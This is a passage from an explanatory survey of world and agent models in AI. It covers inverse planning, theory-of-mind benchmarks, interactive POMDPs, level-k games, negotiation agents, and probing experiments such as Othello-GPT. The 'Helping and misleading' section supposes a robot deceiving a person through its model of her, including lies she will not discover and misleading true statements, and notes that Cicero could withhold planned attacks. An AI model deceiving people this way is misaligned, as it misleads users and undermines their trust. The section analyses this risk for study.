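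In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) made behavior prediction harder still by giving models only a description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, drawn from real counseling and persuasion conversations. The models had to choose which of four continuations followed. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of conversation. GPT-5 was right only 15% to 17% of the time, although it had identified the mental states with at least 93% accuracy.

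Guessing would give 25%, so something about the wrong options must have led GPT-5 to choose them. GPT-4o had written them to resemble the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%, because it could now match the topic. The easier test would have made GPT-5 look competent, but the hard one may understate its ability, since a real assistant would also have the conversation, and models did better as the researchers restored more of it. On a sample of 20 questions, a professional counselor got all of them right, while an expert coauthor and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16.

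Gemini 3 Pro's scores show that a language model can predict behavior from mental states without an inverse planner. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 predate today's leading models, which probably do better. PIP-ToM's benchmarks concentrate on beliefs and goals, so its gains don't show whether it would help such a model predict behavior. The *SimpleToM* results suggest that having the model write the belief down just before making the prediction would provide some of the benefit with much less computation.

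### When the explanation isn't on the list

Inverse planning assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, but often they don't. The parameter β allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If Ana always checks the dishwasher first out of habit, her walk there is equally likely under all three hypotheses and should leave the robot's probabilities unchanged. A robot that assumes she is planning will wrongly conclude that she probably wants a plate. Norms cause the same problem, as with the guest who leaves Ana's cupboards shut. Researchers have responded by modeling people's limits too, for example with planners that look only a few steps ahead. A robot could also learn Ana's habits by watching her for a few weeks, though it would then need to notice when she breaks them.

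Even a perfectly rational person can leave an observer unsure. In the first example, the two hypotheses that made Ana's walk likely both gave it a likelihood of 0.9, so the walk couldn't help the robot choose between them. Their posteriors, 0.29 and 0.64, are in the same ratio as their priors. This is a good reason to report probabilities instead of a single answer, and to wait for an action that separates the hypotheses, such as Ana closing the dishwasher with clean plates still inside. Comparing a system with people's graded ratings, as Ying and colleagues did, can give credit for such caution, unlike tests with one correct answer.

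Choosing the hypotheses is a harder problem. Ana may have come to unload the dishwasher or to hide a present from Ben. Neither explanation is among the three hypotheses, but the posteriors of those three will still add up to 1. Language models help by proposing explanations that no programmer listed, but they can also leave out the right one. Chandra and colleagues argue that a model of one situation, such as the student among the food trucks, isn't a theory of mind, any more than one circuit diagram is a theory of electromagnetism. They propose treating a theory of mind as a small programming language with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which someone can write a new model for each situation. Such a language makes a missing hypothesis easier to express but doesn't generate it.

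A very low total probability can indicate that the right explanation is missing. In the first example, the total of 0.564 is the probability that the robot assigned to Ana's walk before she took it. If she then takes out every plate and stacks them all in the cupboard, her actions will be very improbable under every hypothesis, so the total will be very low too. The robot should then stop dividing the probability among its three explanations and look for a fourth.

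## Planning among agents who also plan

So far the robot has watched Ana as if she paid no attention to it. In a shared kitchen, she also watches the robot and changes her plans when it moves. Suppose they approach a narrow gap beside the table from opposite ends. For the robot, waiting has a penalty of 2 and a collision has a penalty of 10. If its world model gives people a fixed 50% chance of walking on, going first has an average penalty of 5, so the robot should wait. But if Ana sees the robot coming and stops for it nine times out of ten, going first has an average penalty of only 1.

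Ana's policy is now part of the robot's world model:

P(s'|s,a_R) = Σ π_A(a_A|s,a_R) T(s'|s,a_R,a_A)

Here a_R is the robot's action, a_A is Ana's, and the sum runs over all her possible actions. T depends on both actions, and π_A is the robot's estimate of how Ana will respond.

That estimate is hard to get right because Ana's response depends on what she expects from the robot. If she thinks it always gives way to people, she will keep walking and the two will collide. The robot therefore needs to estimate what Ana thinks it will do, which may depend on what she thinks it expects of her. An agent model that contains a model of another agent's model, and so on, is called *recursive*.

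### Interactive POMDPs

The standard formal treatment is the *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. It extends the ordinary POMDP, in which an agent holds a belief over physical states s, by having the agent hold a belief over pairs (s, m), where m is a model of the other agent. This model can be as simple as "chooses every action equally often", or it can be a full agent model with its own belief and reward.

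The levels are nested as in LAW. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise in its world model. Agents can't read or edit one another's models directly, so the robot can change what Ana believes only by doing something she can observe.

For agent i modeling agent j, the belief update is

b'(s',m') ∝ Σ b(s,m) P(a_j|m) T(s'|s,a_i,a_j) O_i(o_i|s',a_i,a_j) P(m'|m,a_i,a_j,s')

with a sum over the old states, the old models and j's possible actions. Two of the factors are new. P(a_j|m) predicts what j does, which for a full agent model means solving j's planning problem. The last factor predicts how j's own belief changes after whatever j is likely to have observed.

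Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-player version of the tiger game, in which the players, here called Ana and Ben, listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door before the next turn. Ana can also hear a door creak when Ben opens it, with 90% accuracy.

Suppose Ana knows that Ben starts with no idea where the tiger is. Both listen, and Ana hears a growl on the left and no creak. Her probability for "left" rises to 0.85, as it would if she were alone. She can also work out that Ben probably heard a growl on the left too. Each of them hears the correct side 85% of the time, so the probability that he did is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

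This matters to Ana because the growls she has heard become useless as soon as Ben opens a door. A level-0 agent would give him a fixed 10% chance of opening each door on every turn. In a three-turn game where Ana starts with no information about Ben's belief, her level-1 model makes a much sharper prediction after the first growl, with a 96.6% chance that he listens again, 2.5% that he opens the right-hand door and 0.9% that he opens the left. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found no difference between the two kinds of agent with one turn to play, but the level-1 agent expected a higher reward with two or three.

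### The cost of nesting

If an agent considers m candidate models at each level of nesting, it has about m^k models to solve at level k. With ten candidates per level, that is 10 models at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each is a POMDP, which is already very hard to solve exactly. With unlimited nesting, nobody can compute the exact answer. Limiting the depth makes the problem finite, but the agent may then fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does.

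*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) offers an early shortcut by extending the particle filter to sample beliefs at every level of nesting. This makes the beliefs manageable but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict which hypotheses are worth checking. In their first test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other on a grid, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer has to work out what Bob wants, which requires working out what Bob thinks Alice wants. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and Bob's two possible goals give 90 hypotheses.

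A network uses the moves so far to propose a few likely goals for Alice. The system then checks each proposal by inverse planning and corrects for how often the network proposes it. With 6 hypotheses, this was about as accurate as checking all 90, while random proposals did much worse. The network on its own identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, but the planner could reject its bad suggestions as long as a good one was among them.

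The second test was a simulated intersection where drivers can't see every car and may honk at someone who hasn't noticed them. Checking nine hypotheses worked about as well as checking all 72. A network that Jha and colleagues trained to predict actions directly, without nested models, never correctly predicted a honk. The method also did better than the alternatives when one driver wasn't paying attention to other cars. But the simulated drivers otherwise planned much as the model assumed, and real drivers may not. The tests also stopped at level 2. Checking fewer hypotheses lowers m, but the amount of computation still grows as a power of the depth.

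### How deep to reason

Deep nesting is often useless, as a guessing game shows. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses expects an average of 50 and should choose 33. Someone who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22, and each further step multiplies the guess by two-thirds. The only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own, is for everyone to choose 0.

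Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in four groups. The average first guess was 36.73, so the ideal guess was about 24.5:

| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 24.5 |

A player who took three steps of reasoning would have done slightly worse than one who took a single step, and guessing 0, the equilibrium, would have been almost as bad as guessing 50. Nobody chose 0 in the first round. Guesses fell toward 0 over four rounds, but it was never the best choice. Players didn't seem to reason more deeply as the rounds went on. The most common choice stayed about two steps below a reference point, which after the first round was the previous round's average.

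With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who guesses 0 can't lose and doesn't need a model of the opponent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses that version to identify people who are good at strategic reasoning. In the larger game, the best guess depends on who is playing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading language models guessed about 18. In a group of such models the best guess would be 12, so 18 is too high, though it is too low for a group of people like Nagel's.

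Famous games are poor tests of language models, which may have been trained on the answers. Players who reason to different depths can also choose the same action in these games, so the action doesn't reveal the depth. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed four games to avoid both problems. In one, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request, plus a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player. A player who ignores the opponent requests 70, the best reply to that is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on.

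They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B at up to ten steps. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models:

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Depth inferred from moves |
|---|---|---|
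| Point requests | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

The low scores in the middle column are all from Sonnet 4.6, which usually stopped one step short. The models rarely miscalculated a best reply, so depth itself wasn't the main difficulty. In some games they found it much harder to work out the opponent's depth from its behavior, though most wrong answers in the auction were only one step off.

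The models also reasoned too deeply when the opponent didn't reason at all, the same mistake as choosing 10 in Nagel's game. They only needed the best reply to the opponent's move, but they went several steps further, even when their chain of thought had correctly identified that move.

When models had to infer the opponent's depth, they were more accurate in trials where their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. For Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 40.3% in those trials and 19.3% in the rest. This may be because such reasoning was more common in easier trials. Sonnet reasoned this way least often of the four models, in 6% of trials, yet its overall accuracy works out slightly higher than the others'.

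### Cicero and Hypothetical Minds

Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for playing the board game Diplomacy, combined a language model with an explicit model of the other players. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves, and reveal them at the same time. A player who can't persuade others to cooperate rarely gets far, but nobody has to keep a promise.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then planned its own moves in response. The planner kept its predictions close to how people play, since a strategy that suits perfectly rational opponents can fail with human allies. A language model then wrote messages based on the moves Cicero planned for itself and the moves it sought from the recipient.

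Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

Cicero's methods were specific to Diplomacy. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) uses a language model to write hypotheses about another player's strategy in plain language, such as "she always goes for the nearest object". It predicts the player's next action from each hypothesis, keeps the hypotheses that predict well, and revises the others. This resembles an interactive POMDP's belief over models m, except that nobody has to list the candidates in advance. *SOM* (2026) also separates building a model of the opponent from using it. Its language model first sets out which observable factors influence the opponent's decision, then predicts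 the decision from them.

### Negotiation with and without an opponent model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tested whether a model of the opponent helps in repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargain over how to split the difference of 20. In the other, two players trade two resources, and each values more the one the other values less. Each player starts with 25 units of the resource they value at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of the one they value at 2.5. If each gave the other all of the resource they value less, the value of both players' holdings would triple.

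Simply remembering earlier rounds rarely helped. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times, their results mostly stayed the same. The researchers' method adds two steps before each move:

1. A language model reads the earlier rounds, summarizes how the opponent behaves, and plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent proposes five different strategies, plays each one to the end against this simulated opponent, and uses the one that earns the most.

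The method was tested with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two roles per game, for 12 comparisons. It had the highest average reward in 11 of them, although several of the leads were within the margin of error. For Qwen3 as a buyer, the method's improvement over the plain model was about two and a half times that from having a model score the five strategies without simulating them. Running the simulation separately usually worked better than asking for all of it within one chain of thought. In the exchange game, the players' combined gains were highest when both used the method.

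Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a flawed opponent model can distort the simulated reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the model's probabilities for each of the opponent's turns are off by at most 0.02, the expected reward over five turns is off by at most 0.10.

Knowing what an opponent wants is less useful if nothing in the system uses that knowledge to plan. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, color and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A score of 0 means that a deal is no better than walking away, and 1 means that the player got everything it wanted:

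| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The informed sellers understood the buyers' priorities and tended to give them what they wanted without asking for much in return. The scores cover only completed deals. Counting failed negotiations as 0 would cut the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller was informed and leave the buyer's average almost unchanged at 0.56. By that measure, giving the seller more information helped neither side.

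The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much they cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also made the models state what they would give and what they wanted in return before every offer. When both sides were informed, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and didn't make the completed deals more efficient. The models still weren't predicting how the other side would reply over several turns, even though each trade could look sensible on its own. Liu and colleagues' software predicted those replies for every strategy it considered, which may explain why their opponent model helped.

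An agent can also play well without a good model of its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a game between a hider and a seeker. Against the opponent used in training, its average payoff as seeker was −13.5 before training and +2.3 afterward, while its average as hider improved from −14.4 to −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. At least as a hider, it had probably learned habits that suited its training opponent rather than a way to predict a new one.

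### Helping and misleading

A robot can use the same model of Ana to help her or deceive her, depending on its reward. Suppose she is walking to the cupboard for her cup, which is in the dishwasher. A robot that can predict how a remark will change her belief, and where she will then go, can tell her where the cup is before she asks. If it were instead rewarded for keeping her off the wet kitchen floor, the same predictions might lead it to say that the cup is in the bedroom. In Jha and colleagues' block game, Bob likewise has to infer Alice's goal whether he wants to help or hinder her. When he picks up a block that she needs, the observer can't yet tell which he is doing.

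Removing the robot's model of Ana wouldn't make it honest. The robot could still mislead her with a true statement, such as "Your cup was in the cupboard this morning," and it needs the model to notice that this would send her to the wrong place. It also needs the model to tell which facts she already knows and which would save her a trip.

If Ana catches the robot in a lie, she will trust it less, and its true statements will become less useful to her. A planner that looks far enough ahead can account for this loss, which discourages lies she is likely to discover. But a more accurate model of Ana also makes it easier to find lies she won't discover. As with the private desk drawer, a designer could remove false statements from the robot's options instead of penalizing them.

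Cicero was designed to base its messages on moves it planned to make. But it could change its plan after sending a message, and it didn't have to tell a player about an attack it was planning.

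## World models that form inside a network

So far, somebody has built or trained each of the robot's models for a purpose, such as updating its beliefs or predicting what an action will do. A network may also form such models without anyone designing it to, since a model of kitchens would help it predict text about kitchens or reach goals in them. A separate world model might then duplicate one the network already has.

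*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers disagree about whether world models form inside a network, and cites Yann LeCun's view that language models that write word by word lack them in principle. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and doubted that intelligent behavior needs internal models of it at all.

### What an agent's choices reveal

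Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an approximation of T(s'|s,a). The proof covers any design and any training method, but it makes these assumptions:

- *The environment* has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, it always sees the full state, and the transition probabilities never change.
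- *A goal* is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the cupboard and then having the door open on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth.
- *The agent* is a policy that takes the history and a goal and returns one definite action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose the cupboard door sticks, and a pull opens it with probability 0.7. Someone who can't see inside the robot can still find this number by offering it bets. The robot will pull the door ten times, and it wins if it turns left first and the door then opens at most r times, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than r times.

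With r = 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times, so the robot should turn right. With r = 7, it has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot should turn left. The value of r at which the robot switches is the median number of openings, and 7/10 is an estimate of the probability that the door opens on a given pull. More pulls give a finer estimate. A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher.

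Richens and colleagues show that the error of the recovered model P̂ satisfies

|P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ √( 2P(s'|s,a)(1 − P(s'|s,a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability. For the sticking door and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 with goals of depth 10 and 0.07 with goals of depth 100. A robot that succeeded only a tenth as often as possible (δ = 0.9) would still reveal the probability to within 0.06 if it could do so at depth 1,000. Rare events are different. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 100 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, so the robot might not know that the event can happen at all.

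The result does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. A robot that only has to open a door on its next move needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive a useful limit on any transition probability from such an agent's choices, even when every choice is optimal.

Inverse planning, which the robot used on Ana, needs a world model to infer a goal. This method instead uses known goals to recover the world model.

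The researchers also tried the method on an agent that violated their assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agent failed completely at some goals of every depth they tested. But its average performance was good, and the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. With a larger δ, a robot could meet the requirement by tossing a coin for every bet, since it would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing.

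The extension to agents that see only part of the world is less informative than it sounds, because it holds even for a robot that sees nothing. The goals refer to the true state, so the robot can reach a goal without noticing. After its first turn, it can move at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually pull the door often enough. It only needs to know which bet has better odds. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that a robot with goals about its own observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

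### What the theorem leaves open

The word "contain" in the title suggests more than the theorem proves. A robot with an enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal would meet all the assumptions, and an outsider could recover the door's probability of 0.7 by offering it bets. Yet that number appears nowhere in the table, and the robot never looks ahead when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't imply that the model is a separate part of the network or easy to read.

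The theorem also doesn't establish that today's language models have world models. To apply it, someone would have to show that a language model completes long sequences of sub-goals reliably enough, in an environment that meets the theorem's assumptions. A real kitchen doesn't meet them, because it has closed doors and people who change their habits.

Two papers look at an agent's memory instead of its policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in the earlier proofs, the agent is told which task it faces, and the world model comes from comparing its choices across tasks. An agent that sees only its own history must hold any such information in memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a result of this kind, also using bets. If an agent does well on average, and many of the bets have a clearly better side, then its memory must distinguish the situations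 that call for different bets. This reveals more about what happens inside the agent, but not what form the memory takes.

### Finding a state inside a network

Researchers usually look inside a network by training a *probe*, a small second network that predicts some fact about the world from the first network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about that fact. A probe has to be simple, because a complex one may learn to compute the fact itself. To check for this, researchers often compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on the activations of an untrained network.

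Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to test whether two language models, BART and T5, kept track of objects in a text. In one task, the text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them, but never states the final contents. A probe on T5 got all the facts right for 75.5% of the beakers, a modest gain over the 62.7% from assuming that nothing changed. The probe also got every beaker right in 14.3% of the texts, while assuming no change never did. In a text adventure, the probe recovered the whole state 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the no-change assumption.

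A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. The activations of Ana's robot might reveal the color of the flowers on the table because the flowers are in the camera image, even if the color doesn't affect how the robot fetches a cup. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

Li and colleagues edited T5's activations using two texts about the same beakers. The first text ended by draining one beaker, and the second ended by draining another. In the activations for the first text, the researchers replaced the part about the second text's drained beaker with the matching part from the second text. Neither text had described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 wrote after the edit made sense if both were. Without the edit, the figures for the two texts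 were 37.9% and 29.1%. So T5 used the information about the beakers in its activations, although the experiment doesn't show whether mistakes in its writing come from mistakes in that information.

### The Othello experiments

T5's training data included a great deal of ordinary text about containers and liquids. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a network only on Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change color. A single move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the color of a square.

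The network, Othello-GPT, learned to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorization alone doesn't explain this accuracy. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

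A two-layer probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output for a single square changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This intervention cut the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that could arise in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

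*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with a story. In it, somebody calls out legal moves in your Othello game, and you discover a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches your board. Training a probe is like finding the grid, and the intervention is like moving one seed and hearing the calls change.

A probe can fail to detect a representation that the network has. Simpler, linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simple linear form and could change the network's moves by editing it. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello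 World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

These results count against the view that predicting the next item can't produce a model of the world even in principle. But the probes found a state, not the transition model T(s'|s,a). Although the network has to account for what each move does to get the board right, it may compute each square from the whole list of moves instead of updating the previous board. The experiments also don't show it comparing the results of several moves before choosing one. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) also mentions research suggesting that such networks hold a collection of rules of thumb instead of one clean model.

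### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can make legal moves without representing much of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

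They therefore proposed two stricter tests of whether a network has a good map. The first checks whether the network accepts the same directions after two routes that lead to the same place. The second uses routes that lead to different places, and checks whether the network can distinguish directions that work from one place but not from the other.

Three networks were trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. The first learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, the second from routes that were shortest after street lengths were slightly changed to imitate the effect of traffic, and the third from random walks. The last column shows how often each network still produced a valid route when 10% of its turns were replaced with random legal turns.

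| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When there were no detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random copying errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a much better map.

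The detours show why the map matters, but the three networks also differ in other ways. Training only on efficient routes gives a network few examples of being off course, so it might fail after a detour regardless of its map. The random-walk network handled these detours even though its map was also incoherent. Telling places apart seems to have mattered more for navigation than recognizing that two routes had reached the same place.

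Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The version trained on about 110,000 championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the detours began. Strong players avoid most legal positions, so their games contain less evidence of the rules. Language models have the same problem, because writers also leave out most of what could happen.

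The researchers found the same pattern in language models that solved small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it should have accepted the same further clues after both, and it did so only 21% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a similar test with planets. After a network learned to predict orbits accurately, it was trained briefly on examples of the forces involved, but the forces it then predicted followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. This test is stricter than requiring an accurate T(s'|s,a), because a model can predict a planet's position without a law of force, as Kepler's did. Still, the result suggests that accurate predictions of one kind are weak evidence of knowledge that carries over to another.

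### Information that a network has but doesn't use

A model can represent a state in its activations and still make little use of it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could learn a small new world from the prompt and then use it. The model reads a walk through a hidden grid in which every position has a name. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test using fruits as the names, so the walk might begin "apple, lime, fig". After a few examples, the model has to say which fruit is two steps to the right of another.

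Lepori and colleagues found that open models encoded the words' new meanings but struggled to use them. Even the best closed reasoning models they tested weren't reliable.

Matsutani and colleagues improved the results by adding up to 32 solved examples before the question. The examples came from other grids of the same shape, each with its own arrangement of fruits. All nine models did better, although the examples didn't show where any fruit was in the grid in question. Examples from grids of a different shape also helped. Probes recovered the hidden grid equally well with and without the examples, so the models hadn't learned a better map. The examples changed where in the activations the map was stored, and probes trained on activations with the examples present couldn't recover the map from activations without them.

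The researchers then erased the map from the activations of three Qwen3 models. When the prompt included solved examples, this did more damage than erasing a random part of the same size. The models had apparently begun to rely on a map that they had mostly not used before. The comparison doesn't rule out that erasing other useful information would do just as much damage. But the experiment shows that a model can fail at a task because it doesn't use its world model, and that a better prompt can help.

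### Models of the author

Text also records what people wanted and believed. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a coauthor of the beaker study, argued that a language model can infer the likely writer's goals, beliefs and other properties from a text and use them to predict what comes next. Suppose an unsigned note in the kitchen begins "I tidied up while you were out. Your cup is in the". The first sentence suggests that Ben wrote it, and Ben thinks the cup is in the dishwasher. A model that inferred this would give "dishwasher" a higher probability than "cupboard".

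One way to write the idea is

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | author, text) P(author | text)

where the sum runs over possible authors, each with their own goals and beliefs. The last factor is inverse planning applied to writing. On this view, a language model doesn't need one consistent set of beliefs, because its training text has millions of authors who disagree. It needs to work out whose beliefs are relevant. Andreas made a narrow claim and supported it mainly with other people's experiments, on models that he described as error-prone.

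If a language model represents what people think, it should be able to use that representation for more than one kind of task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compares theory of mind with *pragmatics*, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, when Ana says "It's cold in here", she may want Ben to close the window. The two skills might depend on the same mechanisms or on separate ones.

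Across 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, average accuracy on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated at 0.68 with average accuracy on 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so this alone is weak evidence of a specific link between the two skills. But theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. That rules out a simple difference in language skill as the explanation, though general reasoning ability could still explain much of the correlation.

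Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked inside the models with a method from brain research. They wrote pairs of stories, such as one about a person with a false belief and one that didn't require thinking about beliefs, and found the units whose activity differed most between the paired stories. Their experiments with these units gave suggestive evidence that the two skills share some mechanisms. Any shared mechanism could hold a reusable representation of beliefs and goals, or it could do something more general that both kinds of question require.

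### Prediction and understanding

Some researchers take an internal world model as a sign that a network understands the world. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model isn't enough for understanding, because tracking states and predicting the next one leaves out part of what people mean by the word. They don't claim that AI models can't understand.

The first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes. The dominoes spring back up after they fall, and their layout tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this, but the only explanation it provides is that none of the neighboring dominoes fell. A better explanation is that the domino stays up because 641 is prime.

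Their other examples come from mathematics and physics. Henri Poincaré observed that a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. A student can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

An obvious reply is that the world model in the first example has the wrong states and should include "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi object that anyone could answer any criticism this way. If researchers can always add another state, the theory can't be wrong, and all the understanding comes from the states they chose.

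That objection works against states that a researcher adds afterward, but it is less convincing for states that a network forms during training, because researchers can test for those with probes and interventions. Suppose a network encoded whether the number was prime, and editing that information changed which dominoes it expected to fall. That would be evidence that the network used the concept, and the experiment could have shown otherwise. The examples from Poincaré and Bohr are harder to answer, because they concern why somebody chose a step or proposed a theory, and T(s'|s,a) predicts only what happens next.

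For many tasks, prediction is enough. Ana's robot can avoid a flood if it knows that her dishwasher leaks whenever the bottom rack is overloaded. If it also knew that the leak happens because a tall pan pushes the door seal out of place, it could take the same precaution with a dishwasher it had never seen.

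## Explicit models compared with reasoning in text

Hu and Shu proposed explicit world and agent models largely because, in 2023, language models that reasoned only in text couldn't plan reliably. But if a language model already tracks states in its activations, or writes them into its chain of thought, a separate world model may add little. Planning problems written in PDDL are a good test of this because PDDL lists each action's preconditions and effects, so a program can check every step of a plan.

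### The case that language models can't plan

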